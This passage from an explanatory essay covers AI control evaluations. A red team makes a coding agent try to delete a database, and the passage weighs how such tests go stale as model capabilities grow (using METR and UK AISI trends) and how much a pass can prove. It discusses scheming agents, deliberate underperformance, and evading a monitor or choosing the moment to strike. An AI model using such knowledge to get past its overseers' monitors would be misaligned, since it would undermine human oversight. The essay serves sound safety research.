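| Changed safeguards | The new version may miss attacks that the old one caught. | Old attacks, and new ones designed against the new version |
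| A leak of information about the safeguards | The agent may learn something that the red team did not know. | The whole test, unless the red team already had the information |

A company can build limits into its systems to keep the agent within the tested conditions, for example by capping the number of tasks a day and refusing to start the agent if the monitor's version differs from the tested one. If the company exceeds a limit anyway, it can return to the tested conditions or give the work to a weaker, trusted model until it has repeated the test.

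A model that trains continuously needs a different arrangement because there is no obvious point when it becomes a new model. The company could repeat the full test whenever total training compute has quadrupled, and require a safety margin large enough to cover the growth between tests. It could also run a few smaller tests after every 25% increase in compute, and pause for a full evaluation if they show a sudden jump in ability. This works only if the model's ability to attack grows fairly smoothly and the smaller tests track that growth.

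The company also has to allow time to respond. In Clymer and colleagues' plan for safeguards against human misuse, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses after release, and the developer must act before the estimated risk reaches its limit. They suppose that a correction takes up to a month, a figure they chose arbitrarily, so the developer has to estimate the risk a month ahead, including how much it would rise if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.

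A company with a coding agent has an easier job in one respect, because it decides when to install a new model, whereas outsiders can discover a new trick at any time. If the test takes six weeks, the company can get access to the new model six weeks early or keep the old one for six weeks longer.

### How quickly new models outgrow an old test

METR measures the progress of AI models by their time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely about software, double about every 3.6 months. Over six months, that multiplies them by:

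2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

If the invented company tests one of the best available models and replaces it six months later with one of the best at that time, the new agent will probably manage tasks about three times as long. After a year, the tasks would be about ten times as long. The earlier pass may not apply to such an agent.

In the company's test, 27 attacks failed without raising an alarm, some perhaps because the agent made a mistake. If a more capable agent succeeded in all 27, the success rate would rise from 1% to 10% with the same safeguards.

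The company will probably also give a more capable agent longer jobs, which set off more false alarms. If each job became three times as long and the number of jobs stayed the same, the 100 false alarms a day would become about 300.

An unchanged agent doesn't become more capable when somebody releases a better model, so its pass doesn't expire after 3.6 months. But outsiders can use the better model to write malicious instructions for the old agent, so a company that relies on the pass as evidence that the agent is safe from outsiders should repeat those attacks from time to time, even if it has changed nothing.

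People often misread time horizons, which do not measure how long a model can work alone (METR, 2026). Models are usually much faster than people at the tasks they solve, so if a company's reviewers read transcripts the next morning, an agent may by then have finished work that would take a person several days.

The individual estimates are also imprecise. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says its human times are probably longer than an expert would need, because the people in its trials knew less about the tasks than professionals know about similar work in their own jobs.

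The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 3.6 months were wrong by 10%, six months of progress would still multiply time horizons by between 2.9 and 3.6. The trend would be biased if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, but the reanalysis could not test this.

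Tripling a model's time horizon doesn't make it three times as capable, let alone three times as dangerous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for them. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

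Time horizons also leave out much of what makes an attacker successful. A model can do well on METR's tasks without hiding anything, but an attacker has to get past a monitor and may have only one chance. A model could be excellent at long programming projects and poor at concealment, or the reverse. Attacks can also be very short. Deleting a database, for example, may take a single command, so an agent that gets better at choosing the right moment could become much more dangerous without any increase in its time horizon.

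UK AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, which is a closer measure of attacking skill. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate the previous November had been 8 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. A doubling time of 4.7 months means a factor of about 2.4 in six months, which is slower than METR's estimate but still fast enough to make an old passing result doubtful.

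Hacking skill differs from the ability to deceive a reviewer who can read everything the agent did. The trends are a good reason to plan for frequent tests, but the company still has to test the next model, because nobody can use either trend to convert a 1% success rate for one model into a rate for the next.

### How much confidence a pass can justify

Even a recent pass depends on many judgements, and researchers who helped develop control evaluations have become less confident about how much a pass can prove. They often discuss this in terms of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

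In early 2024, the researchers who introduced control evaluations thought that well-run tests could probably show a considerable reduction in risk, even for very useful and powerful models. Their example was reducing the risk of an AI takeover to 10% if the models were scheming. They expected such tests to become an important part of safety cases, but admitted that they had no airtight standard for running them and that testers would have to use their judgement.

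Joshua Clymer became more doubtful after helping to write a detailed plan for such a safety case. He had once imagined a control evaluation as a "magical box" that would turn a company's red team, safeguards and computing power into a reliable limit on the risk. In Redwood Research's essay on sketching the safety case, he explains that he gave up this idea because the testers make assumptions at every step, including how they choose the tasks and how they estimate risk from the counts. For example, the tasks might be useless because a real schemer would follow a plan over a much longer period than anybody can simulate.

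Clymer worried mainly about what happens as the safety margin shrinks. When a model is far too weak to defeat the safeguards, a few mistakes in the test hardly matter. He suspected that people considered control a robust argument mostly because the models of the time were "toddler programmers". Once models matched the best human experts and worked much faster, he expected to be very uncertain whether the safeguards would hold.

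Programming agents have since come much closer to that point. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Clymer's doubts therefore matter more for a company testing a leading model in late 2026 than they did when he wrote.

Shlegeris has also lost some of his enthusiasm, but mainly for a different reason. He had hoped that regulators would one day require companies to pass a clearly specified test under conservative assumptions, so that companies would find it hard to win approval with a misleading argument. In Redwood Research's essay on conservative assumptions, he writes that this now seems less likely because he is more pessimistic about strong regulation and AI companies consider such caution too expensive. If AI surpassed human abilities within five years, he thought it more likely than not that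 no leading company would have clear evidence that its plans kept the risk of catastrophe below 1% a year.

He also concedes that the method is less tidy than he once thought. For instance, the company has to decide which models it trusts, and he doubts that the line between trusted and untrusted models will still be clear enough when companies need it most. But he still considers control evaluations promising. He thinks about half of AI control research should make the conservative assumptions, and that a government that wanted proof of low risk could reasonably insist on them.

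Clymer mainly doubts that the evidence can be strong enough, and Shlegeris that anybody will demand it. If a company chooses to run the test voluntarily, Shlegeris's main worry doesn't apply, but Clymer's still does. The company can still use the results to find weaknesses and compare safeguards, since neither use requires a precise estimate of the risk. If it wants to rely on passing the test, it should say which parts of its conclusion come from counting and which from judgement.

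### A written judgement for the invented company

The company's written judgement on its repeated test might read as follows:

> The coding agent may continue to work on the billing and payroll programs under these conditions. A person must approve every change that affects whom the company pays, because the red team has not tested payroll fraud. This judgement is based on a control evaluation in which a red team made the agent try to delete a database. The result does not depend on why the agent might attack, and it is not evidence of whether the agent would. Three of the 300 attacks succeeded, the safeguards caught 270, and 27 failed unnoticed. The success rate of 1% is within the company's limit of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.6%, so the red team will run another 300 attacks. The test no longer differs from real use in the ways that made the first pass unsafe.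 It included tasks as long as the longest real ones, and the monitor had no description of the harm. In both the test and real use, the agent gets its software from a local store and has no internet access. The red team still had the advantages of having read the monitor's instructions and attacking a database with no backup. It was an outside team, paid for each success, and it worked until its results levelled off. It trained the agent on worked examples of the attacks, so deliberate underperformance is less likely than before, but the team may still have missed a better attack. The monitor flags about 1% of honest tasks, which three reviewers can handle. Nobody has measured how well they recognise attacks in their ordinary work. Until the company does so by planting recorded attacks among the alarms, a second reviewer must confirm every decision to let a blocked step proceed, which will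 take about three more people. The company estimates that if the agent attacks, the risk of serious harm is about 6%. Most of that comes from the company's own judgement that the test environment or the red team may have been inadequate. The figure does not allow for reviewers doing worse at work than in the test. The judgement does not cover theft of customer data or attacks by several copies of the agent working together. It lapses if the company changes or retrains the model, gives the agent new permissions, exceeds 10,000 tasks a day or the tested task length, changes the monitor or its threshold, or reduces the number of reviewers. It also lapses if the agent could have learned something about the safeguards that the red team did not know.
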